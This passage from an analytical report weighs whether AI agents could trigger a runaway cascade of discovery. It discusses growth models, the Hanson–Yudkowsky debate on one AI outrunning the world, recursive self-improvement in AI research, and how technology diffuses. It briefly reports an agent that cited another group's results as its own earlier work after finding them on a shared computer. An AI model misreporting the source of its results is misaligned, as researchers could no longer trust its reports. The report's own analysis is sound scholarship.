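The easiest remedy is to ask for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more diverse. Another remedy is to keep agents from becoming more alike as they work. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) reports that increasing one simulation from 100 to 500 agents made it only 0.2 percentage points more realistic, while its measure of diversity fell from 43.2% to 33.3%. A design that kept the agents' internal states different gained 2.4 points of realism from the same increase and stayed much more diverse, at 56.9%.

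Asaria and colleagues have tried the most elaborate remedy, giving agents the institutions of science. Their system has some 10,000 agents, a few hundred of which lead research groups and compete for computing time. Three AI judges score each proposal separately, for method, value and boldness. Some leaders prefer to avoid what others are doing, some build on existing results, and some are sceptics who try to refute them. The sceptics never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Groups share results at occasional conferences, so they have time to try different approaches before learning who is ahead.

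Their first project was to reduce the computing needed to train language models. One group reported a small gain from growing a large model out of a smaller, already trained one. Another group rebuilt the whole experiment and found a gain more than twice as large, equivalent to using about 30% less computing. Other groups tested the claim and did not all agree. The disagreement is encouraging because copies that merely echoed one another would have accepted the first result.

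But outside experts have not reviewed the work, and Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with a single agent or an unorganised crowd at equal cost. The separation between groups also failed at least once, when an agent found another group's experiment on a shared computer, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results.

The best remedy for shared mistakes is probably a check that doesn't depend on the model's opinion. Mathematicians can use Lean for this, but biologists have to rely on experiments, which are the scarcest resource, and shared mistakes would waste them.

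### Could one system outrun the world?

The older dispute over one agent or many was about power as much as discovery. In late 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single minor AI project could quickly become more capable than the rest of the world combined.

Yudkowsky thought a single AI could set off a cascade by improving itself. People can use their intelligence to invent tools, but they can't redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the program that does its thinking and then use the improved version to rewrite it again. He argued that such improvements need not get steadily harder, because in human evolution fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced an enormous gain in ability. He also doubted that one AI's gains would spread to others, because AIs with different designs would have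 trouble using one another's improvements.

Hanson replied that abilities come mostly from accumulating many separate pieces of useful knowledge, and that no small group can produce enough of them alone. A project that buys tools and ideas from others should outpace one that tries to make its own. He also pointed to farming and industry, which both sped up growth dramatically. Neither let one small group leave everyone else behind, because others copied, traded and caught up.

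Events in 2026 so far support Hanson's view of how close the competitors are. OpenAI and Anthropic published disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within hours of each other, and each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP. Yudkowsky can reply that neither company has yet let a model improve itself without people deciding what to do next, so the loop he described has not really begun. He can also say that a general method of learning turned out to matter more than collecting knowledge piece by piece, although that method works only because people had already written so much down.

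Discoveries could come faster and faster even with a dozen companies sharing the lead, so a cascade doesn't depend on one system outpacing the rest of the world. Whether one system could do that matters much more for who would control the results.

### Ten Balabans

Edward Witten told Mint that "ten Balabans" would have finished the Yang–Mills existence proof by the 1990s. He was describing a shortage of one kind of specialist, which copying a model can fix.

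That is one man's guess about a hypothetical, and ten Balabans might have got in one another's way. But it fits the Navier–Stokes proof and the mouse-brain study, which both took a lot of skilled work within one field. A model with expertise only in the relevant field, mathematics or biology, could have done much of that work.

A solution to the mass gap, the unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem, might help to explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons. But Witten sees no earlier work to build on, so on this problem a thousand researchers like Balaban might make no more progress than one. Extra labour is most useful when somebody has already found an approach. Where nobody has, a connection to another field might help, as it did with Erdős's unit distances, or the problem might need an idea that no field has yet.

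### How much has to fit in one mind?

Cross-field transfer does need a single agent that knows every field relevant to a problem, but different agents can work on different problems. To connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, someone had to see the papers on both, but didn't need to have read about lasers. The implant needs one agent that understands the chemistry, engineering and medicine together, though another copy could work on the next implant.

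Searching for such connections also takes labour. If each pair of fields took a week, one copy of the agent would need centuries to search all 44,850 pairs, while 10,000 copies would need about five weeks. So the scenario works best with many agents that share the same education, each with expert command of every field.

Labour alone would be enough for work like Balaban's, for checking long proofs and for sorting through databases. It could produce a large one-off burst of discoveries without any transfer of ideas between fields.

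Across a series of problems, the strongest reason to want a single agent is memory. One discovery can speed up the next only if whoever works on the next knows about it. A single agent with a lasting memory would know at once, while copies have to be told, as OpenAI's staff told the Navier–Stokes groups about the Euler solution. It would be easy to share everything with every copy through software, but Asaria and colleagues cite research in which communities that shared every result immediately tended to settle on one approach too early, and sometimes on the wrong one.

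## Would each discovery speed up the next?

Almost any useful invention speeds up some later research. The Xerox 914, the first commercially successful plain-paper copier, went on sale in 1959 and saved researchers many trips to the library. Some of those researchers worked at Xerox, so the copier helped a little with the design of the next copier. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use it as an example of feedback that faded almost at once. Research was slightly faster from then on, but it didn't keep getting faster.

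A cascade therefore requires each discovery to speed up the next by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Economists have a standard model for comparing these two effects.

### The standard model

In the model, the pace of technological progress depends on how much research people do and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. More research speeds progress up, though twice the research may not double the pace, because some people will be doing the same work. As technology improves, the same amount of research brings a smaller percentage gain. In symbols,

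g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, R is research effort and c is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Doubling research effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1 but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology improves. If β is 3, each 1% improvement in technology lowers the growth rate by about 3%, unless research effort rises to compensate.

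The economist Charles Jones proposed this kind of model in 1995. If research effort grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at λn/β. This has the same form as the equation from Benjamin Jones, who studied the burden of knowledge. An agent that lifted that burden would lower β, though not to zero.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looked for this effect in particular industries, products and firms. It measured research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, and found that it was falling almost everywhere.

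The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The doublings continued for decades, but each one now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much to the pace.

The pattern also holds for the economy as a whole. Using estimates from Bloom and colleagues, MacAskill and Moorhouse report that research effort grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, doubling about every 16 years, while technology grew no faster at the end of the period than at the beginning. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, this implies a β of 3.1. If λ is 0.75, duplication accounts for some of the apparent difficulty, and β falls to 2.4.

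These numbers describe human researchers and may not apply to agents. Part of the decline may come from the burden of knowledge, and part from the falling average ability of researchers that Ekerdt and Wu describe. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that λ should be closer to 1 for AI, because the thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ.

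The meaning of "harder" is also disputed. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. A 1% gain is a much bigger step once technology has improved tenfold, so researchers could be taking equal or even larger steps while the growth rate fell. This is a fair objection to the claim that researchers have become less effective. It doesn't affect the use of the model here, as long as "pace" means percentage growth. Someone counting discoveries per year could get a different answer.

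### A thousand times as much research

Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year and β is 3. Then agents arrive, research effort rises a thousandfold overnight, and it stays at the new level. If A starts at 1, the model gives

A³ = 1 + 0.03 × 1000^λ × t

where t is the number of years since the jump. With λ at 1, A³ is 301 after ten years, so technology is 6.7 times better. At 1% a year, that would have taken about 190 years. With λ at 0.5, technology is only 2.2 times better, which is about 78 years of ordinary progress.

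| Years after the jump | Technology if λ = 1 | Growth rate then | Technology if λ = 0.5 | Growth rate then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000% | 1 | 32% |
| 1 | 3.1 | 32% | 1.2 | 16% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 3.3% | 2.2 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 8.4 | 1.7% | 2.7 | 1.6% |

The gains come very early. When λ is 1, the first year brings about 115 years of ordinary progress, and the next nine years bring a total of 76 more. After 33 years, technology is ten times better than at the start and the growth rate is back to 1%.

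A bigger jump would not prevent the slowdown. Once the burst is well under way, the growth rate is roughly 1/(β × t), which doesn't depend on the size of the jump. A millionfold rise in research would take technology much further in the first ten years, but growth would still be about 3% a year by the end. In this report's terms, that is a very large one-off burst, though people living through the first year would have trouble telling it from a cascade.

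### What would keep growth rising

For growth to keep rising, the improvements in technology have to bring in more research. Suppose that every 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by κ% (kappa), so that R grows as A^κ. Putting this into the model gives

g = c × A^(λκ − β)

If λκ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as technology improves. If the two are equal, growth stays constant, and if λκ is smaller, growth fades. With β at 3 and no duplication (λ = 1), growth speeds up only if κ is more than 3, meaning that a 1% improvement in technology brings in over 3% more research. With λ at 0.5, κ has to be more than 6.

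Even if the condition is met, growth may accelerate slowly at first. With κ = 4, λ = 1, initial growth of 1% a year and no initial jump, technology takes 50 years to double for the first time, compared with 69 years at a constant 1%. The second doubling takes 25 years. In the equation, technology becomes infinite after a century, so the model must stop applying before then. A cascade like this could be under way for decades without anybody being sure of it.

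Even when λκ is below β, so that feedback is too weak for a cascade in which the pace of discovery keeps rising, there can still be an enormous burst of progress. If κ is 2 in the example of the thousandfold jump, technology is about 100 times better after ten years, equal to about 460 years of ordinary progress instead of 190. The growth rate is still falling by then, but it is about 10% a year.

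### Where extra research could come from

Most discoveries do not add to research effort. If fish oil helps people with Raynaud's syndrome, for example, that discovery can keep their hands warmer, but it does not increase the number of scientists. Discoveries create the kind of feedback in the equation only if they produce more researchers, better researchers or the money to pay for them.

Money is the most general way for one discovery to speed up the next. Better technology raises output, and a richer society can afford more laboratories, chips and agents. If output and research budgets both grow in proportion to technology, κ is about 1, which is significant but well below 3.

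Advances in AI research could speed up later discoveries a great deal, because a better algorithm lets the same chips run more agents, or more capable ones, and those agents can work on chemistry as well as on the next algorithm. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI agents doing research grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human researchers.

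Computing power has its own feedback loop, because agents can help design better chips and AI companies can spend their income on more chips. This loop is slower than the one for algorithms, since a chip factory takes years to build, while a new algorithm can spread to every copy of the agent in an afternoon.

In the scenario, discoveries in one field also speed up research in others, as when a new material leads to a better detector. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. They find that automating research can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas through two feedback loops, one between research sectors and one in which higher output pays for more research.

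A network of fields can sustain an acceleration even when a single field can't. As a simplified example, suppose β is 2 in both materials science and physics. Each 1% advance in materials science speeds up physics by 5%, because it leads to better detectors, and each 1% advance in physics speeds up materials science by 1%. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they can, because the two cross-effects multiply to 5 while the two values of β multiply to only 4. If the better detectors sped up physics by only 3%, the cross-effects would multiply to 3 and both fields would slow down.

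Transferring knowledge between fields might strengthen such links, because an agent that knew both materials science and physics could see at once what a new material made possible in physics. But nobody has measured these effects between fields for science as a whole. The most detailed evidence comes from AI research, where the feedback loop is short and companies keep records.

### A century in a decade

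MacAskill and Moorhouse use the standard model to argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. This period would begin soon after AI systems together match the research effort of all human researchers. They think AI will likely reach that level within two decades and could do so much sooner.

They first calculate that, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, progress can run at ten times its normal speed if research effort jumps about 21-fold and then grows by 40% a year. Over ten years, effort would rise roughly 600-fold in total, or about one doubling a year.

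They then estimate how much research effort AI could supply. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer scale up training runs, and AI does not enter a self-sustaining cycle of improving its own algorithms. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times more efficient and the computing power for running models doubles, so research effort grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. That would bring more than 300 years of progress, three times what they set out to show. In their aggressive scenario, AI does speed up its own improvement, and research effort grows 25-fold a year.

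The arithmetic follows from the model, and the margin is very wide. The assumption that a copy of a model counts as another researcher is weaker, because research also needs instruments, materials and waiting time. MacAskill and Moorhouse adjust for this by assuming that thinking accounts for 70% of research effort and physical inputs for 30%, based on labour's share of research spending. To be cautious, they also raise the amount of thinking required from a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold.

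They give several reasons to think that physical limits won't defeat the argument. Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could raise it even if medicine made no progress. Agents could put millions of years of thought into each experiment and find new results in old data. There would be a strong incentive to build more laboratories and, later, robots. The agents could also have advantages that no human researcher has, such as expertise in many fields at once.

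The first of these reasons is the weakest. As a footnote in their own paper points out, a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes much more productive. American farming used to employ a large part of the workforce and now accounts for less than 1% of national income, although farmers have become far more productive. Even rapid progress in mathematics might likewise matter less and less once proofs were abundant and something else was the bottleneck.

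In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the possibility that researchers can divide only some work between them, so that after a point nearly everything depends on experiments that have to happen one after another. In one model of this, a ten-million-fold rise in research effort makes progress only about 13 times faster, even if ideas don't get any harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear".

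Even if the forecast is right, a century of progress in a decade is not necessarily a cascade. The conservative scenario requires research effort to keep growing about fivefold a year, and that growth comes from better algorithms and more chips, not from discoveries in the rest of science. When improvements in algorithms and chips run out, the growth rate falls, as it does after the thousandfold jump.

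### What if some tasks can't be automated?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat production and research as collections of complementary tasks, where more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. As machines take over some tasks, the remaining ones increasingly limit the pace of progress, and society spends a growing share of its income on them. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) returns to this idea of weak links, or bottlenecks.

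The formula for speeding up a single project has the same logic, but here it applies to all research. It differs from MacAskill and Moorhouse's adjustment in one important way, as this example shows. In both versions, thinking makes up 70% of research and physical work 30%, and AI provides a thousand times as much thinking while the laboratories stay the same.

| How thinking and physical work combine | Rise in effective research effort | Progress in ten years, at λ = 1 and β = 3 |
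|---|---|---|
| Extra thinking can partly replace physical work | 126-fold | 122 years' worth |
| Every physical task is still needed | 3.3-fold | 23 years' worth |

The first row uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that effort rises as the 0.7th power of thinking (1000^0.7 = 126), so enough thought can overcome any shortage of laboratories. In the second row, effort can never exceed 3.3 times its starting level (1/0.3), even with infinite thought. Both rows start with the same share of physical work, but the first gives a century of progress in a decade, while the second gives only a little over twice the usual progress.

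Much of the disagreement between enthusiasts and sceptics is therefore about how well thinking can substitute for physical work. This surely varies from task to task. For the implant, a calculation could replace a bending test but not the last years of a trial.

Weak links do not have to be permanent. If robots took over half the physical tasks in the second version, the ceiling would double from 3.3 to 6.7 times. If engineers kept automating half of what remained every few years, the ceiling would keep doubling. Aghion and his co-authors accept this, and derive conditions under which full automation would make growth accelerate or even explode. Their model therefore leaves a cascade possible, but it implies that the last few tasks matter far more than the first ninety per cent. The number of tasks AI can do is therefore a poor guide to how much it will speed up research.

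### How strong is the loop in AI research?

In AI research, each advance should readily speed up the next. Programs can test many ideas quickly, the resulting AI can do research, and companies have strong incentives to pursue this feedback. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI progress could now accelerate without growth in staff or computing power.

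Their condition amounts to λκ > β, or (λ/β) × κ > 1, where λ/β is the return to research. Better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year. Research effort has also been tripling each year, so the return is about 1. In the economy as a whole, β is 3.1 and λ is 1, which gives a return of about a third. AI research has thus been roughly three times as responsive to effort as the average field.

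To estimate κ, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Past data suggest that raising a model's score by one point requires algorithms that are about 15% better. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if a one-point gain makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that gave programmers little measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that is true and the gain built up evenly, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. To reach 15% per point, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

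On those numbers, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.6% to research effort. Such a loop can amplify the effect of the people and chips that companies add, but it can't sustain itself. If companies kept adding both at the same rate, progress in this model would eventually run about 2.4 times as fast as it would without the loop. If engineers are only twice as productive, it would run about 1.4 times as fast.

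This calibration is useful mainly for identifying what to measure. The fourfold gain comes from a survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. They had almost no direct evidence for the most important number, how much a more capable model adds to research effort. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The loop also seems to be getting stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

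### More code, more spending and how much more progress?

The companies' own figures show that their researchers now use AI heavily. Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. At Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

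These numbers measure what goes into research, or what comes out of its early stages. The estimated speedup is smaller for measures closer to actual progress. Engineers who produced eight times as much code thought they were four times as productive, and Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. One would expect this if writing code was never the main constraint and engineers now spend their time waiting for experiments or deciding what to try.

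Anthropic has also reported that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If all the work were essential and AI did its 26% instantly, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, a 75% share would make it four times as fast and a 90% share ten times as fast, so the effect could grow quickly if the share keeps rising.

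Kirgis and colleagues tested a harder part of the work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way.

Two cases can't tell us much about research in general, and the judges may have preferred their own approach to the question. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the team had publicly doubted that self-improving AI was imminent, and that the team admits there is probably no unbiased way to run such a study. The same newsletter reports a rival claim from the company Weco, which says its agent rebuilt its own research software over eight days without supervision. Weco calls this the first experimental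 evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement. Its claim concerns the software around a model, and the dispute is about how long such gains can continue.

A contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives a more measurable comparison. The Decoder reports that people had made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. It gave six AI models a version that people had already improved 78 times and let each model spend up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions.

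Starting from a highly improved version is a severe test, because people had already found the easier gains. Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares an agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but people still have to climb for the rest. A company that brings in the robot will see a sudden jump in its harvest, which could look like the start of explosive growth, but the harvest keeps rising only if each new robot reaches higher than the last.

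### Spurts and shortages

Cunningham and colleagues describe how an acceleration in AI could begin and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each taking half the computing, and AI helps to improve only the second. Making that process a thousand times more efficient cuts the total almost in half, and further improvements to it save very little. Researchers would see rapid progress followed by a plateau, until AI learned to improve the first process too. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

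Computing power could be a harder limit to overcome, because AI researchers use most of it for experiments. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of released models took 10%. A thousand expert agents sharing one cluster of chips would have to queue for it, much as biologists queue for an instrument. One study tried to measure how well researchers and experimental computing can replace each other in AI research, but its results were inconclusive, so the question that separates the two rows of the table above is also open for AI research.

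Better algorithms may need more computing power to work at all. Evidence suggests that many past algorithmic gains helped mainly in very large models. In the most extreme version of this pattern, if an AI company stopped adding chips, new algorithms would soon stop improving its models, however quickly its agents invented them.

More chips require money, electricity and permission. Higher income from AI can supply the money, and this economic loop is clearly operating within AI companies. Electricity and permission are less certain, since local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

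### The September warning

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, is about what would happen if the loop did become strong enough. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

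Their argument rests on the number of researchers. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI systems, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. They say preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they also acknowledge that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent the process.

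The authors signed as individuals, and their main purpose was to persuade governments to prepare. For that, an intelligence explosion only needs to be a serious possibility, so the paper is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop was still too weak. People who see the companies' internal results take the possibility seriously. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) had already put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%. But full automation is different from self-sustaining acceleration. I. J. Good thought the first would certainly lead to the second, whereas in the growth model fully automated research can still slow down if λκ is less than β.

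A rapid acceleration in AI would not necessarily spread to the rest of science either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful elsewhere. Algorithms and proofs are both easy to check, so AI could advance quickly in software and mathematics but slowly in messier fields. The results from 2026 already fit this pattern somewhat, with hundreds of proofs in mathematics but, in biology, an enzyme system whose function is unknown.

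The enthusiast's best reply is that an acceleration in one area might spread to others. For example, a system built only to improve its test scores could discover how to learn a new skill from a few attempts. Agents could then learn laboratory work much faster, and the same discovery would ease several of the limits on physical research at once. Nobody can estimate the chance of that from past growth rates, because β measures how hard ideas have been to find for people, who have always had to learn each field from the beginning.

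## How fast would discoveries change civilisation?

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a laboratory dish. Americans could not buy penicillin from a pharmacy until March 1945.

| Stage | Date | Time since the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Fleming notices the mould's effect | September 1928 | |
| A team at Oxford cures infected mice | May 1940 | 11 years 8 months |
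| The team treats its first infected patient | February 1941 | 9 months |
| Companies have made enough for the Normandy landings | June 1944 | 3 years 4 months |
| American pharmacies sell it | March 1945 | 9 months |

The longest gap fits the scenario well. Fleming published his observation in 1929, but the chemists who tried to purify the active substance gave up. Nearly a decade later, the biochemist Ernst Chain came across the paper at Oxford while reading about natural substances that kill bacteria. A human-complete agent would have read Fleming's paper within days, and its knowledge of chemistry might have saved many of those 11 years.

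An agent could have saved less time in the later stages of developing penicillin than in the earlier ones. The Oxford team's first patient, a policeman, was recovering when the penicillin ran out, and he died. A United States Department of Agriculture laboratory later raised the yield by feeding the mould a waste liquid from cornstarch factories, and found a more productive strain on a melon. Companies then had to learn to grow the mould in deep tanks. An agent might have thought of using the liquid sooner, but people would still have had to build the tanks.

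Even so, three or four years from first patient to mass production was quick. The American government helped pay for the plants, bought most of the output and got rival companies to share results. Approval took little time because trials were small and American law did not require proof that a drug worked until 1962.

The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 went through trials and approval in nine months despite much stricter rules. Researchers had worked on mRNA for decades. Governments also ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could set up production during the trials. Some of the remaining delay was administrative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they have to give at least 15 days' public notice.

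Bhide (2024) lists antibiotics and mRNA vaccines among the technologies that evolved through a long process with many participants. The final stage was quick in both cases, but most of the slow work was over by then. An agent could shorten the reading and reasoning in that earlier work. It could also recommend paying for factories early, but a government would have to accept the risk of wasting the money.

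### Electric factories

To benefit from electricity, people had to change how they worked, whereas a patient can benefit from penicillin without doing so. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the turn of the century. Their share reached about half only around 1920.

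At first, factory owners often replaced the steam engine with a single large electric motor, which turned the same overhead shafts and drove the machines through the same belts. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, house them in a lighter, single-storey building, and stop one without stopping the others. But an owner with a sound four-storey factory had little reason to abandon it, so many waited until the old plant wore out. An agent with expert command of engineering could have designed the better factory in 1882, but that would not have made the old one less profitable to keep.

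The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured such delays more widely in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), using 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Countries adopted newer technologies sooner, which favours the scenario, but the American factories show that adoption is only the first step.

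### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI. Although they call AI "normal", they compare it with electricity and expect its effects to be profound. They argue that a more capable model changes society only after a long chain of events, and that most of the delay lies outside the model.

A discovery changes civilisation in four steps. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a product, early users learn what it is good for, and then organisations and laws change to suit it. The last step is the least predictable because many people have to act together. For example, American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems this causes are obvious.

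Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cites figures suggesting that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about a quarter more productive during the hours they used AI.

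These figures date from 2025 or earlier and are a poor guide to current use. The distinction still matters because slow adoption can delay discoveries as well as their benefits. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so people have to use a system before its makers can improve it much. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades.

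Faster research may not help society much either if everyone uses it to compete for the same rewards. Suppose AI lets every laboratory write twice as many grant applications while the budget stays the same. Each laboratory has to write more to keep the same chance of funding, reviewers have twice as much to read, and no more science gets done. Narayanan and Kapoor see such arms races in research and in legal services.

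They don't think a self-improving AI would escape these limits, because redesigning its own software would not remove obstacles outside that software. But they concede they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they go too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI resembles past technologies. As a criticism of the word "normal", this seems fair, since a slow change can still be very large. Crawford (2025), in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, notes that farming spread at about a kilometre a year, yet he counts it as one of only three basic ways of producing things in human history. He adds that inventors built steam engines in the early 1700s, but horses still pulled most ploughs and carriages until the early 1900s. The objection does not show that AI will spread any faster.

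### An economy that builds its own workers

If people and buildings cause the delay, AI might shorten it by replacing both. A company run by agents would not have to retrain its staff. Crawford points out that AI workers would all be copies of one trained model, so the company could test a new way of working and give every copy the improved version. Factories would take longer to change, unless robots could build them.

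Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast that could happen. He starts from American government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aircraft maker buys aluminium, for instance, and the smelter buys electricity and ore. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

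Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody could staff them. If factories could make their own workers, owners could put most of the output into more factories. Binder calculates that physical output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

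Cheap robots would make the investment attractive. A robot that costs $30,000 and does the work of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a slower example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. New power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, not counting time for permits. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them were doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years. Even at this pace, they would transform industry within a couple of decades.

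A slow step doesn't necessarily limit how fast the whole system grows. If a mine takes three years to open but the number of robots doubles every year, the robots can start many more mines at once in each new round, although the first round still takes three years.

Binder also expects a slow start. Electricity supply would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Investors would compete for a limited supply of machine tools and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive. The maker of a new medical implant might have to wait longer for its equipment, because it would be bidding against companies that build robots.

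In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the expansion into phases. AI directs human labour in the first phase, and fully automatic factories come only in the second. A human-complete agent could begin the first phase without any robots, but the pace would still depend largely on people.

The second phase depends on AI being able to do skilled physical work. Binder argues that a system capable of every remote job could also control a robot. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which is good evidence that machine hands are adequate when a competent mind controls them, but much weaker evidence that AI will soon be able to control them competently. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. In 2026, AI agents still had trouble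 learning on the job. Binder says that current systems are not close to the AI he has in mind, and that his attempts to automate his own work have failed.

He has a good answer to the worry that robots may never do everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This assumes the workers can switch tasks. If the remaining task is connecting high-voltage cables, a former accountant will need training, as may nearly everyone else available.

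Binder is less convincing about adoption. He calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty over whether AI of this kind will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But uncertainty about when diffusion will start doesn't make it shorter. He adds that people have adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet, though Narayanan and Kapoor would call that a fact about deployment.

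The two sides also disagree about regulation. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who expect advanced AI to remove the faults of human institutions. Binder accepts that regulation would slow change but thinks it would not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that didn't. This is plausible for steel and weapons, which give a country an advantage over its rivals. It is less plausible for medicines, because a permissive country's approval would not put a drug into hospitals elsewhere.

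Binder's calculation assumes no new technology, so civilisation could change enormously without a cascade of discovery if people built far more of what they already know how to make. But a cascade confined to mathematics might change very little outside universities for years.

### What different inventions need

The wait after a discovery varies so much between kinds of invention that an average would be misleading.

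| Kind of invention | What has to follow the discovery | Has anyone shown that it works? |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A download, then changes in how people work | Yes |
| Materials | A cheap production process, durability tests and products designed to use it | Yes |
| Medicines | Trials, approval and reliable manufacture | Yes for many diseases, but not for reversing human ageing |
| Energy systems | Power plants, grid connections and falling costs | Yes for solar and nuclear fission, but not for commercial fusion |
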